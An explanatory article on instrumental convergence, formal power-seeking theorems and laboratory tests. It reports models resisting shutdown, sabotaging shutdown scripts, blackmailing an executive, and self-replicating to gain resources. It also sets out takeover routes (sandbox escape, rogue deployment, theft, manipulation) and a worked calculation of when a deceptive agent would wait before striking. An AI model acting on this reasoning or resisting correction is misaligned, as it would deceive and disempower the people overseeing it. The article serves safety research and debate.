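# Instrumental convergence and the speed of resource-seeking takeover by AI

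## What instrumental convergence is and what sets the speed of a takeover

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, including survival, money, computing power and influence. Computer scientists and philosophers developed it from about 2007 onward to predict how advanced AI would behave when nobody knows its exact goals. The worry is that an AI system that keeps gathering such means will come into conflict with the people who hold them now, and in the worst case will end up in control. Whether an AI would try this is a separate question from how fast it could succeed. The speed depends on much besides the AI, including computer security, the habits of banks and suppliers, how long it takes to build a power plant, and the people who might switch the AI off.

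### A chess robot and what it needs

The usual illustration is a robot that plays chess. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave it a single goal, to win as many games as possible against good players. That goal doesn't mention survival, but the robot can't win games once someone unplugs it, so a robot that can reason about the future has a reason to keep people away from the plug. It also has a reason to store copies of its data in several places, because damage tends to be local. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. It could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

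*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the survival part of instrumental convergence in a single sentence about chess and off switches, and reports that a nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends.

The robot's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to win at chess. Staying switched on and having money are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it win. If its final goal were instead to calculate the digits of pi, its instrumental goals would be almost the same. "Instrumental convergence" refers to this overlap in instrumental goals across different final goals.

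Saying that a robot "wants" something need not imply that it has an inner life. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) points out that all such words can be read as metaphors without weakening the arguments, as long as the system acts as if it had goals. The systems in question today are AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a bank account.

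### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The original list is older than the 2013 version of the chess robot. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in a conference volume in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have these drives:

- to model their own operation and improve themselves
- to clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is
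- to act more and more like the rational agent of economics
- to protect the utility function from modification, and to protect from corruption whatever they use to measure their success
- to protect themselves from harm
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently

These instrumental goals are connected. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) explained that a better algorithm benefits a system for the rest of its existence, which makes self-improvement very attractive. But a change that accidentally alters the system's goals does damage for just as long, so the system has reason to understand itself before changing itself, and to protect its goals while it does. The chess robot would even resist an owner who wanted it to play checkers as well, because that would leave less time for chess.

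The word "drive" is slightly misleading. Omohundro used it for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open that designers might counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected that the word suggests an urge. Most people have a good instrumental reason to fill out a tax return, but they don't have a drive to do it.

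Bostrom also gave the thesis its name and its standard form. Certain things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five. Two of them, self-preservation and resource acquisition, are familiar from the chess robot. Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals unchanged, because a future self with other goals will not work for the present ones. Cognitive enhancement means getting better at reasoning, and technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values.

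Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Together, they imply that if we know only that a machine is very intelligent, we can't infer whether it cares about people, but we can infer something about what it will find useful.

The survival argument applies only if an agent's final goal concerns the future. Even then, a program that can make exact duplicates of itself has little reason to preserve any one copy, so long as something with the same goals continues. Even a very limited goal can lead an agent to seek resources without end. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, with ever smaller benefit. It would continue if it had no better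 use for the effort and using the extra resources had no downside it cared about.

That last "if" matters because an agent may find the effort not worth it if it lacks technology that makes resources easy to gather, or if it is surrounded by rivals of similar strength. Convergence is therefore a claim about reasons that hold under certain conditions. It also concerns aims and not methods, and Bostrom expected a superintelligent agent to pursue the convergent goals in ways that people would not think of.

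### From motive to catastrophe

Most of the convergent goals can be grouped together as ways of keeping or gaining power. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals until it dies, and that resources, information and better thinking all add to that power.

An AI can fail harmfully without resource-seeking, which means getting money, computing power, access, equipment or human help beyond what its assigned task allows. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because its objectives are flawed, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People may die, but the failure doesn't spread. That changes if the AI hacks into other computers to plan its deliveries better, which is resource-seeking,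 or fights attempts to remove it from the grid.

Carlsmith made the best-known argument that such behaviour could lead to catastrophe. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as hacking, engineering and military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would get them. The argument has six steps, each conditional on the ones before it, and all concern what will happen by 2070.

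| Step | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | Whether the agent can exist |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | The motives of humans |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | The motive of the AI |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them | The motive of the AI, with a first portion of success |
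| Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | Success |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | How bad the outcome is |

Instrumental convergence supports the rows about the AI's motive but not the row about success, because power can be useful to an AI that is unable to get it. Carlsmith says explicitly that an AI that seeks power may fail to gain it, especially on a large scale. He put the probability of the whole chain at roughly 5% in 2021, then above 10% a year later. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes the motive rows. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that a goal can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point of catastrophe.

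Motive and success are separate questions, but they affect each other. Carlsmith remarks that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. The easier power is to get, the more agents will seek it, and an agent that expects to fail has less reason to try.

The success row describes a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people can no longer reverse it. Many AI systems could bring this about even while competing with each other. As Carlsmith notes, no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have still lost out to humans, and people could end up in a similar position. A takeover also doesn't have to be violent, since an AI could gain much of its power by selling things that people are glad to buy.

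### Why speed is a separate question

Carlsmith deliberately left out any assumption that events move quickly. The six steps of his argument have a deadline of 2070 but no set duration, so a takeover would satisfy the argument whether it took a weekend or thirty years.

A large literature covers the speed of AI "take-off", the passage from one level of capability to a much higher one. The speed of takeover can be very different, though the two are easy to confuse. An AI might go from mediocre to brilliant in a month and then wait years for the factories its plan requires. Or capabilities might rise slowly for decades while companies hand over their warehouses, laboratories and power grids to AI systems. A takeover might then need very little time, because most of what it required would already be in place.

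An agent may have reasons both to seize resources soon and to wait, so its motives don't settle how fast a takeover would be either. Omohundro argued that agents will prefer to get resources sooner, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. But Carlsmith points out that an agent with long-term goals may behave well for years after people put it to work, because open power-seeking is not yet worth the risk of getting caught. A patient agent could therefore behave well for a long time and then take over quickly, and observers would learn little about the speed of the takeover from the quiet period alone.

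### Taking, persuading and building

Omohundro wrote that if others have resources, an agent has reason to get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. To estimate the speed of a takeover, it is more useful to sort these methods by what the agent has to wait for.

Taking existing resources is potentially the quickest approach. An agent might escape its sandbox, the computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems, and then steal money or passwords, or break into other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It might also set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of itself that keep running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for it. All of this can happen at the speed of software. Security defences slow it down, and Carlsmith points out that an AI's hacking skill matters only relative to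 the security of its time, which will also have improved. Theft is also limited because it moves computers and money between owners without adding to the world's supply of either.

An agent can also get resources through people. It can buy, rent, hire workers, make promises, flatter or blackmail. An AI could hold many such conversations at once, so the number of helpers might grow quickly, but each conversation still moves at the pace of a human who sleeps, wants a contract and needs approval to spend money. Each of these people might also get suspicious and tell someone.

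An agent that needs new factories, power plants, robots or chips has to wait for them to be built, and building sites are very hard to hide. Chip factories cost billions of dollars. Some kinds of research also need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which Carlsmith counts among the limits on even a very capable system. The delay caused by construction times, supply chains, permits and the slow adoption of new methods is called industrial inertia. Better thinking can improve a power plant's design and perhaps shorten its schedule, but physical steps such as letting concrete set still take time.

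Building offers growth in return. If machines could build more machines without human labour, the new machines could add to production in turn, leading to an industrial explosion, a period of very fast growth in physical production. Such growth is usually measured by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. One way to estimate the doubling time is input-output analysis, which records what each industry buys from every other and uses those records to compute how output can grow.

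The three routes overlap. An agent short of computing power could hack into existing computers, rent them or manufacture its own, and any serious plan would probably combine these. The speed of a takeover therefore depends first on how much the AI systems need to build. Construction times hardly matter if they can win with the machines that already exist, but may almost entirely determine how long a takeover takes if they must first replace the millions of people who keep power stations and mines running. How automated the economy is at the start also matters, because an AI can direct an automated factory much more easily than one that depends on human workers.

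### The race against human response

Years and months are not by themselves the right measure of speed, because people can respond. Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, to approve or refuse it, and to stop it. A takeover is fast in the sense that matters if it finishes before people have noticed it, agreed on what to do, and acted. With the clock starting at the first act of resource-seeking, this gives a rough condition:

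$$T_{\text{acquire}} < T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{agree}} + T_{\text{act}}$$

Suppose an agent needs two days to steal enough computing power for its next move. That is slow if the owner of the computers looks at the usage every morning and can cut the connection by lunch. Suppose instead that AI systems spend ten years building up an industrial base that people come to depend on. That is fast if governments need twelve years to agree that there is a problem. (Both sets of numbers are invented.)

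The condition is only rough because its terms affect one another. Secrecy delays detection, but it also slows acquisition, because an agent that has to work through shell companies cannot easily order a hundred thousand robots. Delay also makes it harder to respond. A laboratory that sees an AI try to open a Bitcoin wallet, an example from Carlsmith, can shut the system down. This is much harder once the AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Seizing some of those servers can still be worth a lot, because it slows the AI even when it does not stop it.

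Reaching agreement may well be the slowest of the human steps. Carlsmith compares it to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, while the problem kept growing. Carlsmith grants that the comparison is imperfect, because harm from an AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. Some decisions, such as recalling a product, also take very little time.

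Industrial inertia slows a takeover by an AI that needs new factories and power plants. It also slows the response of people who have come to rely on AI systems, because they would need years to replace those systems before it was practical to switch them off.

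## Formal arguments on whether AI agents would seek power

These delays matter only if AI agents try to take over. The chess robot example makes it plausible that some would, but it assumes a particular goal, and an agent with another goal might behave differently. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove results about agents whose goals are unknown. Critics accept the mathematics but dispute how far it applies to AI systems that people have actually trained.

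### Turner's theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known result, using Markov decision processes. These are the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, the training of an AI system by rewarding some of its behaviour.

In this model an agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves it to another state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away therefore counts for about a thousandth of its size if $\gamma$ is 0.5, and about 90% if $\gamma$ is 0.99. An optimal policy gives the agent the largest discounted total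 it can get.

Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be that largest total for an agent that starts in state $s$ and has the reward function $R$. Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_R$ stands for the average. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The fraction in front undoes the discounting. A reward of $r$ at every step from the next one onward has a discounted total of $r\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the fraction gives $r$ again.

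To illustrate the formula, suppose a robot must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, which is permanent. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, where the robot must pick one room and stay in it for good. Shutdown and the three rooms each get a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that is shut down gets shutdown's reward, which is 1/2 on average. A robot in the corridor can pick the room with the highest reward, which is 3/4 on average. The corridor therefore has a power of 3/4 and shutdown a power of 1/2. The rooms contain no money or weapons, so the corridor's extra power comes entirely from the choice of rooms.

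Now suppose the robot is patient enough to ignore the one step it spends in the corridor. It will choose shutdown only if shutdown has the highest of the four numbers, which happens a quarter of the time.

That quarter depends on the assumption that rewards are random. Turner and colleagues avoid the assumption by defining "most reward functions" differently. Under their definition, something holds for most reward functions if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many rearrangements of them favour it as oppose it. For example, rewards of 9 for shutdown and 5, 2 and 1 for the rooms can be arranged among the four places in 24 ways. The 9 lands on shutdown in 6 of them and on a room in the other 18.

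The proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, exchanging its values for shutdown and the first room produces a function that makes the first room best. Each function that favours shutdown produces a different function this way, so the functions that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. With three rooms there are three such swaps, which is why the odds are three to one against shutdown being the robot's best choice.

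The general theorem extends this argument to much larger environments. Suppose turning right gives an agent a copy of every option it would have after turning left, plus some others. Under some technical conditions, turning right is then optimal for most reward functions at any discount rate. Exact copies are rare, but the result applies far more widely to an agent that maximises only its long-run average reward, because then only the outcomes it could settle into matter. The paper's example is a position in the video game Pac-Man where a ghost kills the player if the player goes left. Thousands of possible long-run outcomes lie in the other directions, so most reward functions favour staying alive, although hardly any of those functions resemble the game's real score.

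Seeking power isn't always optimal, even under these definitions. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one route leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the route to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

The theorem also assumes an agent that sees everything and never makes a mistake. The paper points out that this can give odd results. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, so by the formula you have the power to win the lottery. The paper suggests measuring a limited agent's power by the best policy the agent knows about. It also states that its results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The claim that patient agents would pile up resources at the expense of others appears only as a conjecture.

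Turner later became much more critical. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about the result, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems want what people intend. Turner objected that the theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, whereas reward in real training strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, and the resulting system may not pursue reward at all.

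*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. It covers many ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices based on learning. Many of these are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the system's settings can redirect its choices toward other outcomes. Rearranging these settings instead of the rewards extends the counting argument to agents that are far from perfect. This repairs the part of the earlier theorem that Turner came to reject. However, the result still concerns most settings, and training doesn't pick settings at random.

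### When an agent strips a region of resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) directly models the pursuit of resources in a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions are possible only with certain resources. The agent values each region according to that region's state and follows the strategy that leads to the highest total value at the end.

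The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that may use resources at first but returns them all and produces more. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose a cheap lunch is available in a region where people live, and the agent's goals don't depend on what happens there. If the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, every optimal strategy involves extracting resources from the inhabited region.

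An agent acting optimally will extract resources from an inhabited region it cares about if they are worth enough elsewhere. For example, if the best and worst possible states of the region differ by 10 points for the agent, and the resources would add more than 10 points elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent values 1s. It can burn any digit, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. If the agent gives the inhabited region no weight, and other regions have enough 0s for it to change, it burns all the inhabited region's digits or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it burns the 0s there or changes them into 1s, leaving at most one. In both cases, people who wanted a particular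 pattern of 0s and 1s lose it.

The model also gives reason to doubt that AI systems would rather trade with people than rob them, because its agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would. The far larger supply of energy elsewhere in the universe would not stop the agent from taking what is on Earth, because an agent that can have both will take both. The paper estimates that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and animals on it hold around 100 million joules of chemical energy. Anyone who argues that a powerful agent would leave this energy alone has to argue that collecting it would use more resources than the energy is worth.

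Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds little of this surprising, because it was already obvious that an agent indifferent to people will treat them badly. Thorstad argues that designers choose how much weight the inhabited region gets and could make it large, in which case resources would flow toward people. An agent could also estimate how likely people are to consider an action catastrophic, and rate the action lower the higher that likelihood is.

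The toy world suggests that placing a large weight on people's region protects them only if the agent values what they value. If it cares a great deal about their region but only likes 1s, it will fill their homes with 1s. Designers therefore need to make the agent's values right as well as strong. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is hard because human preferences are complicated, but they assume this rather than derive it from their model.

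### What attracts an agent with random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory, the theory of rational choice, to test Bostrom's list of convergent goals. Gallow asks which choices an agent with randomly selected desires is more likely to make, and finds that it is biased toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. Gallow finds no bias toward most of the goals on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources.

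Random desires in this sense are about whole ways the world could go, so the agent is as likely to dislike a world in which it owns a bank as to like it. In a single choice between two actions, random desires favour each equally often. This may seem to contradict common sense, since money is useful for almost anything. But money can make a difference only through the choices it opens up afterwards, and on that point Gallow's third bias agrees with Turner's theorem.

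The bias against chance is less well known. Suppose an agent has three options, two of which lead to certain outcomes while the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the value of each outcome is drawn from the same bell curve, the coin toss is the best option about 30% of the time, and each of the certain outcomes about 35%. The coin toss is less often the best because its value is the average of two outcomes, which tends to be closer to the middle. This bias counts both for and against takeover, because an agent in full control of the world would leave little to chance, but trying to get control is a gamble.

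Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence probably leads to catastrophe. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. In Tarsney's model, an agent with a random utility function moves through a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses, and at others chance determines what happens. "Random" means that no outcome is favored in advance and that the agent could have any utility function, as long as it cares about something. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about.

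A random agent is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers every lottery the other does and some extra ones. If the range of lotteries is wider in every direction, as it might be with more money or computing power, the agent almost certainly chooses that option. Survival fits this pattern because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery as one that doesn't survive. Free information also fits because an agent can always ignore it.

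So power is a convergent goal in a precise sense. But real options rarely fit this pattern, because choosing one usually rules out something that another would have left open. Tarsney proved that no measure of power that ranks every pair of options can reliably predict what a random agent would choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

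| Agent | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Whether the veto or the boost gives an agent more power depends on its goals, because an agent that is easy to please wants the veto and one that is hard to please wants the boost.

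This problem goes away when power is nearly absolute. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so it would have no use for a veto or a boost, and nothing else could be better for it, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-total control, which people can't yet study. It may predict rather little about agents in a world like the present one, including the AI systems people can study now, because even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

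### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad stresses that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it. Carlsmith's argument requires a wide range of agents not only to pursue power, but to go so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people, fairness and the law matter too. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the people who live in them.

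How reassuring this is depends on how much the agent could gain. In the resource model, a weight of 10 points stops protecting people once harming them would bring the agent 11. A large enough gain can therefore outweigh a scruple that works like a weight. A scruple could instead work like a rule that excludes an action such as bank robbery however large the gain, but the model can't represent such rules.

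Those who expect catastrophe often add that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that such agents were very simple, and that language models understand far more about what people want. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a system says about an imaginary case may differ from what it does when it has the chance. Only tests of its behaviour can show whether the two differ.

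Thorstad then raises three objections to Turner's theorem. The simplest is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone. A defender can answer that people control the off switch, so an agent needs control over people to be certain of surviving. Tarsney's work supports part of this answer. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so meek that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can get its way only if the others can't prevent it. The defender's answer therefore shows how shutdown avoidance could lead to conflict, but not how far the conflict would go, so Thorstad's objection stands on that point. An agent might be satisfied with a hidden copy of itself, or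 with being so useful that nobody wants to switch it off.

Thorstad uses the Dreamland case to challenge the counting. He imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose the robot at the fork gets another door, which leads to a Dreamland of 100 states, so that there are now 104 places where it could end up. By the reasoning that made shutdown best a quarter of the time, the best place is in Dreamland about 96% of the time, one of the three rooms about 3% of the time, and shutdown about 1% of the time.

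If the reasoning is sound, designers can easily make agents safe by building them a Dreamland. If it is unsound because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do. In that case, the original result about shutdown is also in doubt.

A defender can say that we should count only differences the agent cares about. If Dreamland is treated as a single state, there are five places, and one of the rooms is best 60% of the time. But a critic can treat the three rooms as a single state as well, and then the robot goes on working only a third of the time. The count depends entirely on how finely the agent's goals divide up the world. Companies train AI systems to do things in the outside world, which is a decent reason to expect the systems' goals to divide it more finely than Dreamland. With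 that argument the original conclusion still holds, but it now depends on how people train AI systems as well as on symmetry.

Thorstad's remaining objection, and the most serious, is that we learn very little about an agent from the fact that most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who enjoys robbing old ladies. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to be a criminal, because his values came from upbringing and reflection rather than a random assignment of numbers. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

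The best available answer is that training may not settle what an AI system would do with a real opportunity to take total control. Thorstad grew up among people and had years of practice in treating them decently. An AI system can't practice handling a real opportunity for total control, because even the first one would have real consequences. Where training leaves the system's values open, it is more reasonable to treat them as if they were random. However, values often carry over to new situations. For example, most people have never had an opportunity to rob a central bank, but most of them wouldn't do it if they had one.

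The defender also doesn't need to show that most AI systems would seek power. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and that much lower chances might be too. As a made-up example, suppose good training reduces the chance that a system resists shutdown from 75% to 1%, and developers train 100 systems independently. The chance that at least one resists is then about 63%. Real systems share data and methods, so they don't fail independently. Resisting shutdown is also a long way from takeover, but the example shows that Thorstad could be right about most AI systems and wrong about some.

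The theorems are best taken as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. Anyone who knows about the agent's training or its behavior in tests should move away from it, possibly a long way.

### Acting now or waiting

None of these results includes a timetable. Turner and colleagues state that they make no claims about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale. Their discount rate applies per time step, and a step could last a millisecond or a decade. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent cares only about the final state of the universe, so it gains nothing by seizing a region's resources early rather than late unless having them early helps it get more.

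To predict when an agent would seek power, we need to know its chance of success, how that chance changes over time, and what might happen to the agent while it waits. Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it.

Suppose an agent could attempt a takeover today with a 10% chance of success. In a year the chance would be 40%, because the agent would have more access and better tools. But there is a 50% risk that its developers will replace it before then. Count success as 1, whenever it comes, and everything else as 0. Acting now is worth 0.10. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20, so the agent waits. In general, if $q$ is the risk of replacement, waiting pays when

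$$(1-q)\,p_{\text{later}} > p_{\text{now}}$$

With these chances of success, the agent waits as long as the risk of replacement is below 75%. At 80%, waiting is worth only 0.08, so the agent acts immediately even though it will probably fail. If its replacement would share its goals and have the same 40% chance of success, waiting is worth 0.40 whatever the risk of replacement.

Waiting eventually stops being worthwhile, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%. Once the agent has a 40% chance, waiting another year with the same risk of replacement is worthwhile only if its chance would rise above 80%. An agent that misjudges any of these numbers will also misjudge when to act, and an overconfident one will act too early.

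The agent can also keep doing its job. Suppose it values the results of its ordinary work at 0.3 on the same scale, and would lose them if a takeover failed. It would turn down today's 10% gamble but accept the 40% gamble next year. An agent that values those results at 0.5 would turn down both. The two agents would behave identically until next year, when only the first would attempt a takeover.

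This arithmetic underlies Bostrom's account of an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. In a similar account by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the agent trades with people as long as trade gains it more than force would, and stops once it has what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". This reasoning assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the agent's prospects improve faster than its risks accumulate. If computer security improves as quickly as the agent does, the agent's chance of winning stays at 10% and it has no reason to wait.

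Developers can influence this choice by replacing their systems more often. In the example, raising the risk of replacement from 50% to 80% cuts the overall chance of a takeover from 20% to 10%. It also leads the agent to make its attempt today, whereas at the lower risk there was a 50% chance that it would never make one.

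## Laboratory tests of self-preservation and resource-seeking

A patient agent may behave well until it has a chance to misbehave, so researchers create that chance in tests. They put a language model in a situation where it could avoid a shutdown or take something it has no permission to use, and count how often it does. Other tests measure ability, regardless of motive. They check whether a model can earn money or set up a copy of itself when told to, and whether it can keep what it gets.

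### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, gave thirteen models easy maths problems. Each model worked in a terminal and ran a command whenever it wanted the next problem. Partway through, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the model learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for instance by disabling the script.

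In an early round, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown and in 79 of 100 when the prompt did not, a result that made the news. In the full study, several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the script despite an instruction not to. The highest sabotage rate in any condition was 97%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation. The model had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and the prompt did not specify which took priority. When they explicitly gave the shutdown priority, the sabotage stopped in the models they tested, including o3.

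Ambiguity about which instruction took priority probably explains much of Palisade's result, but not quite all of it. Models resisted shutdown more often after reading that they would never run again, which doesn't change which instruction takes priority. They also ignored the request to allow shutdown more often when it was in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which should carry more authority than a user's message. Both effects could be quirks of training unrelated to survival.

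*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future ones will unless people intervene substantially, and that some of those will resist even when the result is an existential catastrophe. Palisade's test, in which some models disabled a shutdown script, supports the first claim. It gives much weaker support to the third, and the paper argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could even count against widespread resistance. A model stood to lose only the chance to finish some arithmetic, and its cheating hurt nobody, so the test can't show how a model would weigh its own survival against serious harm.

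### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, also from 2025, describes a scenario in which a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. In the first demonstration, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to the executive's wife and superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in various scenarios. In the main blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

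The researchers separately varied whether the company's plans clashed with the goal in the model's instructions and whether the company meant to replace the model. Either condition alone was enough to produce blackmail in some models, and blackmail almost disappeared when both were absent. Some models blackmailed the executive even when their replacement would have the same goal.

That last result is strange if the models were reasoning about instrumental goals, since the successor would have served the same goal. Perhaps the models valued survival for its own sake, or perhaps they had read many stories in which a threatened machine fights back and continued this one in the same way. Neither explanation is an example of instrumental convergence, although the executive would be in danger either way.

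The story is also very contrived. Within a few emails, the model learns of a threat, a deadline and a secret it could use, and it has almost no other way to save itself. In a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, but added that it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

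These rates are now out of date. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests and examines less dramatic failures, such as agents that alter records, hide a code change, or mislabel a transcript. Better scores on the old scenarios may not, by themselves, be strong evidence of better behavior elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) found that training a model directly on cases like the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better.

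### Benchmarks of instrumental goals

A single dramatic scenario is little evidence of how common a tendency is, so some researchers have built larger collections of scenarios. An early one, InstrumentalEval, by Yufei He and colleagues (2025), contains 76 tasks in which a model might take up an instrumental goal that nobody assigned. In one case, a model told to make money tried to replicate itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests a range of leading models in escape scenarios for runaway growth in the resources they take and for behaviour driven by survival.

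A model's statements about whether it wishes to survive are poor evidence, because developers train models to deny any such wish. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, suppose a company must choose between an old system and a slightly better new one. A model that recommends the new system when cast as the new one, but the old system when cast as the old one, is favouring itself, regardless of its stated motives. This method avoids the problem of conflicting orders, because the model's only task is to give good advice. However, it measures a bias in judgement, and a model with that bias would not necessarily act to prevent its own replacement.

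### Cheating on ordinary tasks

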